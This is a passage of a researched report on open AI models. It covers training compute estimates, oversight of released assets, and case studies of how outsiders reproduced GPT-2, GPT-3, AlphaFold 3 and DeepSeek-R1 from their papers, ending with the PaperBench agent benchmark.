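Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. But they report that Apertus 1.5 8B follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight models, and leads fully open models of its class on knowledge. Specialised models do better than Apertus at understanding images and transcribing English.

The largest K2 model comes closer to the leaders. IFM compared it with four open-weight models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The K2 model ranked first or second on most tests of programming and multi-step work with tools, but it was weaker at expert-level science. These are the developer's own results, and the comparison left out Kimi K3, which outscored GLM-5.2. The improvement still seems real, because an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, scored the K2 model 30 points above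 its predecessor on the same index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more than twice as many tokens. That is a good result, but both models are far smaller than the leading ones. The larger Olmo 3 dates from late 2025. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, called the 32-billion-parameter version the best base model of its size. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), makes the narrower claim that it was the best fully open one, a few points behind strong open-weight models on several kinds of test.

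Compute explains part of the gap between open-weight and fully open models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 8B scored 67.2 in mathematics and 46.2 in programming, against 55.1 and 32.4 for the fully open Olmo Hybrid 7B, but Qwen took nearly seven times as much compute to train. However, Moonshot's Kimi Linear scored 68.5 in mathematics with less than half the compute of Olmo Hybrid, so data and design must matter too.

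### Estimating the compute

For each token in training, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out the gradients takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations in all:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token actually uses count.

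GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so suppose it manages 40% of that:

3.15 × 10^23 / (0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 hours

A thousand such chips would take about 29 days. The formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text, but its results are close to published figures. For Olmo 3 7B, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Olmo Hybrid* reports 2.6 × 10^23.

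The table uses the same assumptions for other models and counts both pre-training and the longer-text training after it. For comparison, the last row gives the largest estimate that Epoch AI, a research institute, had published for any model by September 2025. Larger runs have probably taken place since.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hours on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
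| Olmicro 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10^22 | 190,000 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 700,000 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 million |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 10 million |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, including Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 16 million |
| Epoch AI's largest estimate | | | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion |

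A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it took. The 32B K2 model took nearly twice as much compute as the 375B one, because the 32B model uses all its weights for every token. Epoch AI's largest compute estimate is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

Rental prices depend on the chip and the contract. At an assumed $2 an hour for an A100, training GPT-3 would cost $1.4 million and training the largest K2 model about $11 million. Newer chips cost more per hour but do far more work. Ai2 trained Olmicro 2.7B in about a week on 128 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours, so each B300 did the work of about nine of the A100s in the table. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model took about a day on eight B300s, which B could repeat for less than $2,000 even at $10 per chip-hour.

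These figures cover only the training that ended up in the finished model. The largest K2 model was rolled back 40 times during pre-training. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, equivalent to some 45,000 hours on an A100. Most of the others were presumably smaller. The Apertus team also lost an entire first run.

Experiments add to the cost of building a model, and a good paper can save B some of that money, though it can't reduce the cost of the final run. The K2 team did 54 training runs to choose a batch size for its largest model, testing two batch sizes and nine learning rates on each of three small models. B can read the answer in a table. The Apertus team ran a small-scale test of each text source it considered adding, and B can skip those tests too.

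### How researchers borrow compute

Liang and colleagues suggested that developers could release compute as cloud credits, which researchers spend on a cloud provider's machines. Credits for a developer's API are less useful to B, because they pay for running an existing model. Public programmes also offer machine time. In the United States, researchers can apply for time on government and company computers through the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Hosted training services are a third source of compute, but they work much like the fine-tuning APIs in the first section and usually start from an existing model.

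The grants can be large by academic standards. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the NSF and Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure for science. If Ai2 spent all of it on A100s at $2 an hour, it would get 76 million hours. That is enough to train GPT-3 about 108 times or the largest K2 model 14 times, but only about 7% of Epoch AI's largest estimate. Ai2 is using newer chips, which should provide more compute per dollar, but a project like this also has to pay for staff and experiments. The award also went to a single institute. An academic with a few thousand hours could repeat the smallest Olmicro run many times but couldn't attempt GPT-3.

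Unlike the other indirect assets, compute is used up when someone uses it. Many researchers can read the same paper or train on copies of the same dataset, but an hour of chip time given to one isn't available to the others. The Apertus team trained its 70B model on only half the tokens it had planned because it wanted the machines for its next project. The team thinks this cut is one reason the 70B is hardly better than the 8B with images and sound.

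### Oversight of published and lent assets

A developer can't recall published code or data, just as it can't recall downloaded weights. Deleting a dataset's files may not get rid of it, because outsiders could recreate it if its sources and scripts remain public. The Apertus team used its scripts to recreate parts of its prepared text after an automatic clean-up on the Swiss supercomputer deleted them.

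Owners can gate data, as happened with the K2-Horizon datasets in September, and ask who wants it and why. But a gate works no better for data than it did for the LLaMA weights, since anyone who gets access can pass on a copy. An owner who wants lasting control can keep the files on its own machines and let researchers search them or run approved programs on them there. The owner can then log each search and end access, much as an API provider can.

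IFM's own cluster shows how a lender can control compute. Every training job runs under an account with a set priority, and the scheduling software can interrupt the job to make room for other work. A lender could use the same controls on a borrower's job. However, the lender might not be able to tell what the borrower is training unless it requires an explanation of the project first or inspects the code.

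Oversight therefore depends on whether outsiders receive a copy of an asset or only use it on the developer's machines, not on whether the asset is direct or indirect. Outsiders receive copies of downloaded weights and published datasets, but they use APIs and lent compute on the developer's machines. With lent compute, the developer's control can end when training does. If a borrower trains a model and downloads the weights, the developer can refuse to lend again but can't take the model back.

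## Did the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers give the models away?

A published paper is as hard to take back as a published dataset, so it matters how much of a model the paper gives away. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are good cases to study because OpenAI described each model in a paper while holding back the weights of the largest version, and other teams then tried to build their own.

### EleutherAI's claim and Stanford's reply

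In a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI claimed that over 99% of the harm from releasing GPT-3 had happened as soon as the paper came out. The paper had shown that the method was simple and that it worked. Any organisation with enough money could build a similar model, whether or not OpenAI shared the weights. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do over 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

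EleutherAI gave no calculation for the 99%, and it had a reason to favor the conclusion. It was building an open version of GPT-3, and if publishing the paper had already done nearly all the damage, releasing the weights of a copy could add little.

A year later, Liang and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They wrote that a paper with enough detail could be functionally equivalent to releasing the model, but only for actors with large resources. They thought papers fell short of this in practice, and cited as evidence the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while building their own version of GPT-3.

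Part of the disagreement is about what readers learn from a paper. A paper at least shows that something is possible, which a press release could do nearly as well. It usually also explains the method, and it may give the exact settings, which saves readers some of the experiments needed to make the method work. EleutherAI was thinking mainly of the proof that it could be done and the simplicity of the method, while Liang and colleagues were thinking of all the work that remains after reading the paper.

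Someone who downloads a model's weights gets its full performance on the same day and pays nothing for training. A paper is a good substitute for the weights if outsiders can use it to build a model that performs as well, without much delay and at low cost. A paper can meet some of these conditions and not others, as the GPT-2 paper does.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper in February 2019. It was worried about misuse, such as machine-written disinformation, so it released the model in stages, starting with a small version and ending in November with the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI also released the code that defines the model and the program that splits text into tokens.

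In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had reproduced the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimates that it took him about 200 hours, although he had never worked with this type of model or with Google's TPU chips. He later said that OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need" in an interview for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work.

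Leahy had to guess some of the rest, including how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training, how it had used dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of a model while it learns), and how it had joined separate texts together. He couldn't fit the model on his chips with Adam, the update rule he believed OpenAI had used, so he switched to one that needs less memory.

Leahy's model was much weaker than GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who had led the development of a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right, but hadn't used enough data and had probably missed some important settings. So a few gaps in the training recipe may have been enough to make the model much weaker.

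Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy explained the risks of misuse to him but didn't fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 was not very dangerous but that the precedent mattered, because developers of more powerful systems would need to feel free to delay a release. Leahy agreed and withheld the model.

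In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a better reproduction. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training it at about $50,000. Their model predicted text slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most datasets, but better than the next size down. By these measures, the GPT-2 paper was a fairly good substitute for the weights, because the loss of performance was small, the delay was six months and many organisations could afford the training.

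But the students had help beyond the GPT-2 paper. They adapted Grover's training code, which Zellers and colleagues had published in May, and kept most of its settings. They had to work out how to clean the data themselves, since the GPT-2 paper gave few details of how OpenAI had done it. They threw out documents of fewer than 128 tokens, and later found from samples of OpenAI's data that OpenAI had kept some with as few as 40. They wrote to the GPT-2 researchers several times to clear up details but got no answers.

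The $50,000 also covers only one training run. According to Shevlane, the project used $500,000 worth of computing to train ten models, varying things such as the dataset, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 therefore ranges from under $10,000 to $500,000, depending on how long the builder can wait and whether the other nine runs are counted.

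Google donated all of this computing to the students, and also gave Leahy computing that he valued at about $43,000. It had a commercial reason to do so. Programs for training large models have to suit a particular kind of chip, so every project that ran on Google's chips made them easier for others to use. Nvidia competed by publishing the training code it had used to build a model with 8.3 billion parameters on its own chips. Companies that sell computing thus supplied some of what people needed, beyond the paper, to build the model.

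In September, Salesforce published the weights of a model slightly larger than GPT-2. By November, withholding the full GPT-2 offered very little protection. OpenAI released it that month, and one of its staff admitted that the similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane still considers the staged release a partial success, because about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download anything comparable.

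That delay reflects the developers' restraint as well as the difficulty of the work. Nvidia kept its model's weights private, and Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 timed the release of their own models to OpenAI's schedule. The delay might have been shorter if these companies had published as soon as they could.

### GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 was much harder to reproduce. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper appeared in May 2020 and gave the architecture and hyperparameters, but OpenAI published neither the training code nor the data.

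Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It covers nine models of this kind, including GPT-3. The table shows four of the later models, with Cottier's assessment of their performance.

| Model | Developer | Date | Performance compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
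| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020 | Better | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Significantly worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | About 2% less accurate on standard tests | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Very likely significantly worse | Anyone who accepted the licence |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the paper, though it didn't tell the public until December 2021. Other companies had comparable models from May 2021, and some of them, such as AI21 and the Chinese company Inspur, offered theirs through APIs. This timing fits EleutherAI's prediction about well-funded organisations and is close to OpenAI's estimate, which EleutherAI cites, of a lead of about six months at best.

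The examples in EleutherAI's post are weaker evidence. The post lists six models to show that others were catching up, but two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper and so can't have resulted from it. A third, PanGu-α, didn't meet Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model.

It is also unclear whether DeepMind needed the paper. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, but he thinks it could be anywhere from one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the paper, from inside information or from the excitement that followed publication. If it came mostly from the excitement, a short announcement with no technical details might have had much the same effect.

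EleutherAI's own attempt went more slowly. The group formed in July 2020 and consisted of volunteers, most of them from outside academic machine learning. EleutherAI's account of its first year describes months of work on the Pile, which it assembled because OpenAI had not released its data. The group also struggled with badly documented software for Google's chips. In January 2021 it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company that offered free use of Nvidia chips if EleutherAI published the resulting weights, and it began writing new code for those chips. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, add that volunteers sometimes lost interest or delivered their work late.

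While it waited, EleutherAI used its spare Google chips to train GPT-J-6B, which it released in June 2021. The model performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, so the volunteers could make the method work at that size. But the project's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used only about a sixth of the compute that went into the full GPT-3. EleutherAI had argued in 2021 that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could. The volunteers couldn't build one as large as the full GPT-3, and the main obstacles were hardware and engineering rather than anything the GPT-3 paper had kept secret about the method.

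Meta came closest to reproducing GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) took most of its architecture and hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. When the prompt contained no worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 tasks. On one reading test, Meta couldn't get OpenAI's published scores even by querying GPT-3 through the API, so the two companies had probably run the test differently.

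Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original, a threshold he called somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B barely qualified, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. In January 2023, he added a correction saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. If so, no open model in his study had fully matched GPT-3 two years after the paper, even though Meta had used most of GPT-3's published settings to build OPT-175B.

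The data may be part of the reason. Meta combined existing collections, including parts of the Pile, into about 180 billion tokens of text. It planned to train on 300 billion, so the model must have been trained on much of the text more than once. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Google's PaLM did better than other models mainly because its data was higher quality and more varied. The same could be true of GPT-3, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this without the company's data.

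### What Meta's logbook recorded

Liang and colleagues cite a 114-page logbook that covers the training of OPT-175B on 992 A100 chips between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022.

Hardware failures caused much of the trouble. They forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 servers over two months. For each manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, took those out of use and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. *OPT-175B*, a web page that collects figures about the project, estimates that the chips were training for only 52% to 59% of the time. This estimate assumes that the chips always ran at the top speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

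The model itself caused problems too. Meta had planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of its peak. But the loss sometimes diverged, meaning it shot up and didn't come back down. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate, so the actual schedule had several unplanned changes.

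They also had to choose the right checkpoint to restart from. OPT stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values. To keep small gradients from being rounded to zero, the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during training. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse towards zero while the activations in the last layer grew sharply, so they picked restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations were about to shrink.

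Early in the run they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits how far one unusual batch can move the weights:

gradient used = gradient × min(1, c / size of gradient)

The gradient's size is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With c at 1.0, a gradient of size 2 shrinks by half. The engineers lowered c to 0.3 for part of the run, which would shrink the same gradient to 15% of its original size. They also tried replacing AdamW with the simple update rule from the first section, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back.

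Meta couldn't have learned from any paper which servers would break. A more detailed account of GPT-3's training might have prepared the team for the divergences, but the engineers would still have had to choose a fix each time. The logbook therefore supports Liang and colleagues' view that a paper isn't enough for full reproducibility. It is weaker evidence against EleutherAI's view, because Meta finished the run in about two months. The problems were expensive, but a company with spare servers and engineers on call could manage them.

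### How much did the published and missing pieces matter?

Cottier estimated how much each piece was worth, giving intervals that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Asset | Project | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, published | A GPT-3 replication | Saved 8% of the total compute cost, about $440,000 | 1–20%; $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| Hyperparameters, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved two weeks | 0–6 weeks |
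| Training code, not published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved two months | 1–6 months |
| Training code, not published | OPT-175B | Would have saved two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Data and processing code, not published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost four weeks | 1–10 weeks |

These figures rest largely on judgement. For the first one, Cottier started with his own guess that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's compute. He then asked a researcher who had trained large models at a company, and who put it at about 10%. He gave that answer three times the weight of his own:

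(3 × 10% + 35%) / 4 ≈ 16%

He then halved the result to 8%, because a team without the GPT-3 paper could have borrowed settings from papers on similar models. He got the dollar figure by taking 8% of $6 million, his estimate of the cost of all the compute behind OPT-175B.

The estimates for code are based on how long the projects lasted. EleutherAI worked on its training code for more than a year, and Meta's logbook spans about 11 weeks. For data, Cottier knew that removing duplicates from the Pile had taken several days and assumed that the whole process took at least ten times as long. Four weeks is shorter than the months of work EleutherAI describes on the Pile, but much of that work may not have delayed the model, because the volunteers did it while they were still developing their earlier code and had no large cluster to train on.

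Although the estimates are rough, they suggest that the published settings helped less than the missing code would have, at least for EleutherAI. But the 8% doesn't include everything a paper can save. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that the experiments behind a model sometimes take ten times as many resources as the final training run. A team that reads about a successful method can skip many of those experiments, and that could save far more than $440,000.

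Using the GPT-3 paper to build a similar model was also much cheaper in late 2021 than when the paper came out. Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. He attributes most of the difference to newer chips. The A100s that Meta used could do up to six times as much training as OpenAI's V100s for a similar rental price.

### Why the same paper is worth more to a rich laboratory

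Meta already had most of what the GPT-3 paper left out: a large cluster, full-time engineers, its own software for splitting a model across many chips, and text from earlier projects. It could use the paper's tested design and starting values almost immediately. EleutherAI read the same paper but had to find volunteers, collect text, write code and persuade companies to donate chips. That is why Cottier thinks the missing code added about four times as much time to EleutherAI's project as to Meta's.

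The most useful part of the paper for a leading laboratory such as DeepMind may have been the evidence that a much larger model was worth paying for. Cottier thinks such laboratories gain little from open code and weights published long after the original model, because they have their own code and have usually moved on to better models. He was 90% confident that training code published after a delay would speed up their next models by at most a month.

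By contrast, a group with half a million dollars could have done a lot with released weights, but it would have found the GPT-3 paper almost useless because it couldn't afford to train a large model. Cottier estimated that someone could use BLOOM to write as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year with about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in wages. The compute for building OPT-175B cost about $6 million. Cottier later revised his view that running these models is generally much cheaper than developing them, so the gap may be smaller.

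The main problem with EleutherAI's 99% figure is that it could only be right if nearly all the harm came from organisations rich enough to train their own GPT-3. Yet EleutherAI itself calls troll farms cheap, easy to run and a more serious threat than language models. A cheap troll farm couldn't have trained GPT-3 from a paper, but it might well have used the weights. EleutherAI was right that the paper did little to hold back wealthy laboratories, but probably wrong to treat them as nearly the whole risk.

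### The falling cost of GPT-2

The GPT-2 paper has become a better substitute for the model over time. In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, showed how to train the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, for $20. According to Willison's *28th May 2024* (2024), the training took 90 minutes on eight A100 chips and used Karpathy's free code and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

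The version OpenAI held back in 2019 is about 12 times as large. By the formula in the previous section, training it on the same amount of text would cost about $240. A larger model needs more text to do well, but even ten times as much would cost only $2,400, compared with the $50,000 Gokaslan and Cohen reported. The code and data that they and Leahy had to put together are now free to download.

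GPT-3 has also become cheaper to train, but it is still much less accessible than GPT-2. Karpathy estimated that training its 350-million-parameter version would cost about $2,000. A single training run of the 175-billion-parameter version would still cost about $1.4 million at the prices assumed in the previous section, not counting experiments or failed attempts.

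## What have later papers allowed others to reproduce?

GPT-2 took about five years to become cheap to rebuild. Since then, outsiders have nearly matched one important model within months of its paper, while experienced engineers working from another paper fell well short of its published result. How close outsiders get depends a lot on what else was public when the paper came out.

### AlphaFold 3

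In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules attached to them, such as DNA or a drug. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a programmer can turn into working code. DeepMind did not release the code or weights at first, so outsiders could use the model only through a website that limited how many predictions they could make and which molecules they could include.

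After many academics objected, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024 and began giving the weights to academic researchers for non-commercial use. The weights are still available only from DeepMind, which decides who gets them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same results on different kinds of chip, therefore released its data without the weights. The predicted structures in that data are also limited to non-commercial use.

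Drug companies could read how AlphaFold 3 worked, but they couldn't use the weights commercially, even after DeepMind released them to academics. The paper was therefore more valuable to them than the weights, provided that somebody built a new model from it.

Several teams reproduced AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates its preprint to 20 November. DeepMind released its own code the same month, probably too late to help the MIT team much. In January 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, described its model Protenix as a "comprehensive" reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Zhou, Lu and colleagues later worked on scaling up such models in *SeedFold* (2025). The OpenFold Consortium released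 a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, a paper by that model's developers, compares AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on structures from the CASP15 prediction contest and a second test set. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead overall, but the differences were within the margin of error for how proteins fit against each other and against small molecules. All three models often predicted structures with serious physical flaws. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed every physical check, compared with 43% of Boltz-1's and 27% of Chai-1's. For Boltz-1x, a later version of Boltz-1, the share was 97%.

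Other researchers have found a wider gap on harder problems. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, each model produced 100 structures for every complex, and AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors bind to their targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites another test, FoldBench, in which AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of antibody complexes, well ahead of the other models. Many modern drugs are antibodies, so this is a serious weakness for a company that has to rely on a reproduction.

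The newer Boltz-2 has narrowed the gap, though it isn't clear by how much. A review, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, reports that it beats AlphaFold 3, especially on antibodies. However, *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below AlphaFold 3, and *Benchmarking open-source tools* also ranks AlphaFold 3 first for structure. It seems more likely that Boltz-2 is still slightly behind than that it leads. Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, so its developers have done more than reproduce AlphaFold 3.

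AlphaFold 3's paper was thus a good substitute for the weights, and a much better one than GPT-3's had been. The main reason is probably that biologists have deposited experimentally measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, for decades, so nobody had to spend months assembling a dataset like the Pile. AlphaFold 3 also learned from structures that other models had predicted, and Boltz-1's developers think this extra data explains AlphaFold 3's advantage on complexes with DNA and RNA. The cost must also have been manageable, since a start-up and a university group could both afford it.

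### DeepSeek-R1 and the Open R1 project

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, but not the training data or the code for preparing the data and training on it. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, one participant called the missing code the "secret sauce".

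Hugging Face set out to rebuild the missing parts, using the paper as a guide. The plan in Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) has three steps:

1. Reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.
2. Reproduce R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training to get a finished reasoning model.

Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025, four months after R1 came out. It published 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. This model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024 and 89.0 on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 51.3 and 93.5. The cost was probably modest, because Hugging Face wrote its training commands for a single server with eight H100 chips. A year later, Hugging Face still hadn't marked either of the other steps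 as complete on the project's page.

Hugging Face finished only the step that could use R1's weights. It didn't need DeepSeek's training data for this, because it could run R1 and collect new solutions. For the second and third steps, it had to work out the reinforcement learning from the paper and find suitable problems to train the model on.

Hugging Face also had trouble reproducing some of DeepSeek's test scores. The R1 paper describes sampling between 4 and 64 answers to each question, but doesn't give the number used for each test. DeepSeek reported a score of 70.0 on AIME 2024 for its 70-billion-parameter distilled model, but Hugging Face measured 63.0. Both companies tested the same weights, so a difference of a few points between an original model and a reproduction may mean very little.

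### What the R1 paper left out

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a better test of how much the R1 paper discloses. The team tried to repeat one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, in which reinforcement learning had raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 to 47. They started from the same model and used the same basic method, GRPO, but their first run scored 30.

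In GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and the answers compete with each other. The DAPO team had the model write 16 answers to each problem. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, then calculated the answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can usefully move before the model writes new answers, usually to 20% in either direction.

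The team found several problems with its first run and fixed them one at a time. Each row from the third onwards adds a change to everything above it.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47 |
| The DAPO team's first GRPO run | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
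| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

The first and third changes deal with long answers. The original program punished any answer that reached the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, which gave the model a misleading signal. The team first left such answers out of training, then added a penalty that grew over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

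The second change raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower one unchanged. The team made it because the model's answers were becoming nearly identical. Under the 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Training therefore kept reinforcing tokens that were already likely, and the model had little chance to produce anything new.

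Equal weighting matters because GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so the model learns too little from long answers, whether they are good or repetitive.

The team's last change was to discard problems whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and to draw new ones until the batch was full. In such problems all the scores equal the mean, so the formula gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. This change added eight points, the largest gain in the table, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

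The team published the finished method in March 2025, two months after R1. It reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used, but the experiment was still large for a university group. Each round of training used 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens, or at most about 168 million tokens.

The DAPO team suspects that the R1 paper omitted critical details, and points to other groups that had similar trouble. But DeepSeek may not have used these techniques. It may have overcome the same difficulties in other ways or had better practice problems, which outsiders can't check because it didn't publish its data. The DAPO team had to make its own set of 17,000 problems, rewriting many of them so that the answer was a whole number that a program could check easily. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

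Either way, a capable team using the paper reached 30 points and had to find the remaining 20 by experiment. The team then published its code and data so that others wouldn't have to repeat the search. By May 2025 there were enough attempts of this kind for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). None of this work reproduced R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the model in the DAPO experiment.

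### OpenAI's o1

R1 was itself a response to OpenAI's o1, which had no such paper. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved when the model used more computation on each answer, but it didn't explain how to do this. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Skila AI, a directory of software projects, describes as matching o1 on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. By March 2025, xAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot also had reasoning models.

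As with GPT-3, leading laboratories may have gained most from learning that the approach worked. They could also distil o1's answers, as the researchers in Shanghai did.

DeepSeek also had a head start. It had introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. It might have developed something like R1 without o1, though perhaps later.

Withholding the method thus seems to have given OpenAI a lead of only a few months. It is hard to tell how much shorter the lead would have been if OpenAI had published a full paper. Working from DeepSeek's paper, the DAPO team needed two months to match DeepSeek's smaller experiment, but that was a much easier task than building R1.

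The o1 case is weaker evidence about groups with fewer resources. A company with thousands of chips can try many versions of an idea until one works, but a group that can afford only a few large training runs has to start close to the right settings. A paper that gives those settings is therefore more useful to the smaller group.

### Can AI agents turn papers into code?

Large laboratories owe part of their advantage to their engineers, and AI agents can now do some of that engineering work. If an agent could read a paper and write the missing code, the paper would be more useful to anyone without engineers.

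Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this at OpenAI, in *PaperBench*. They asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch. The agents could search the internet but not look at the original code. Each agent had to write a script that would run on a fresh machine and produce the results.

The researchers worked with the papers' original authors to break the 20 tasks into 8,316 small requirements. Each covered whether the agent had written the right code, whether the code had run, or whether the results matched. A language model marked each requirement pass or fail, and a paper's score was the weighted average of these marks.

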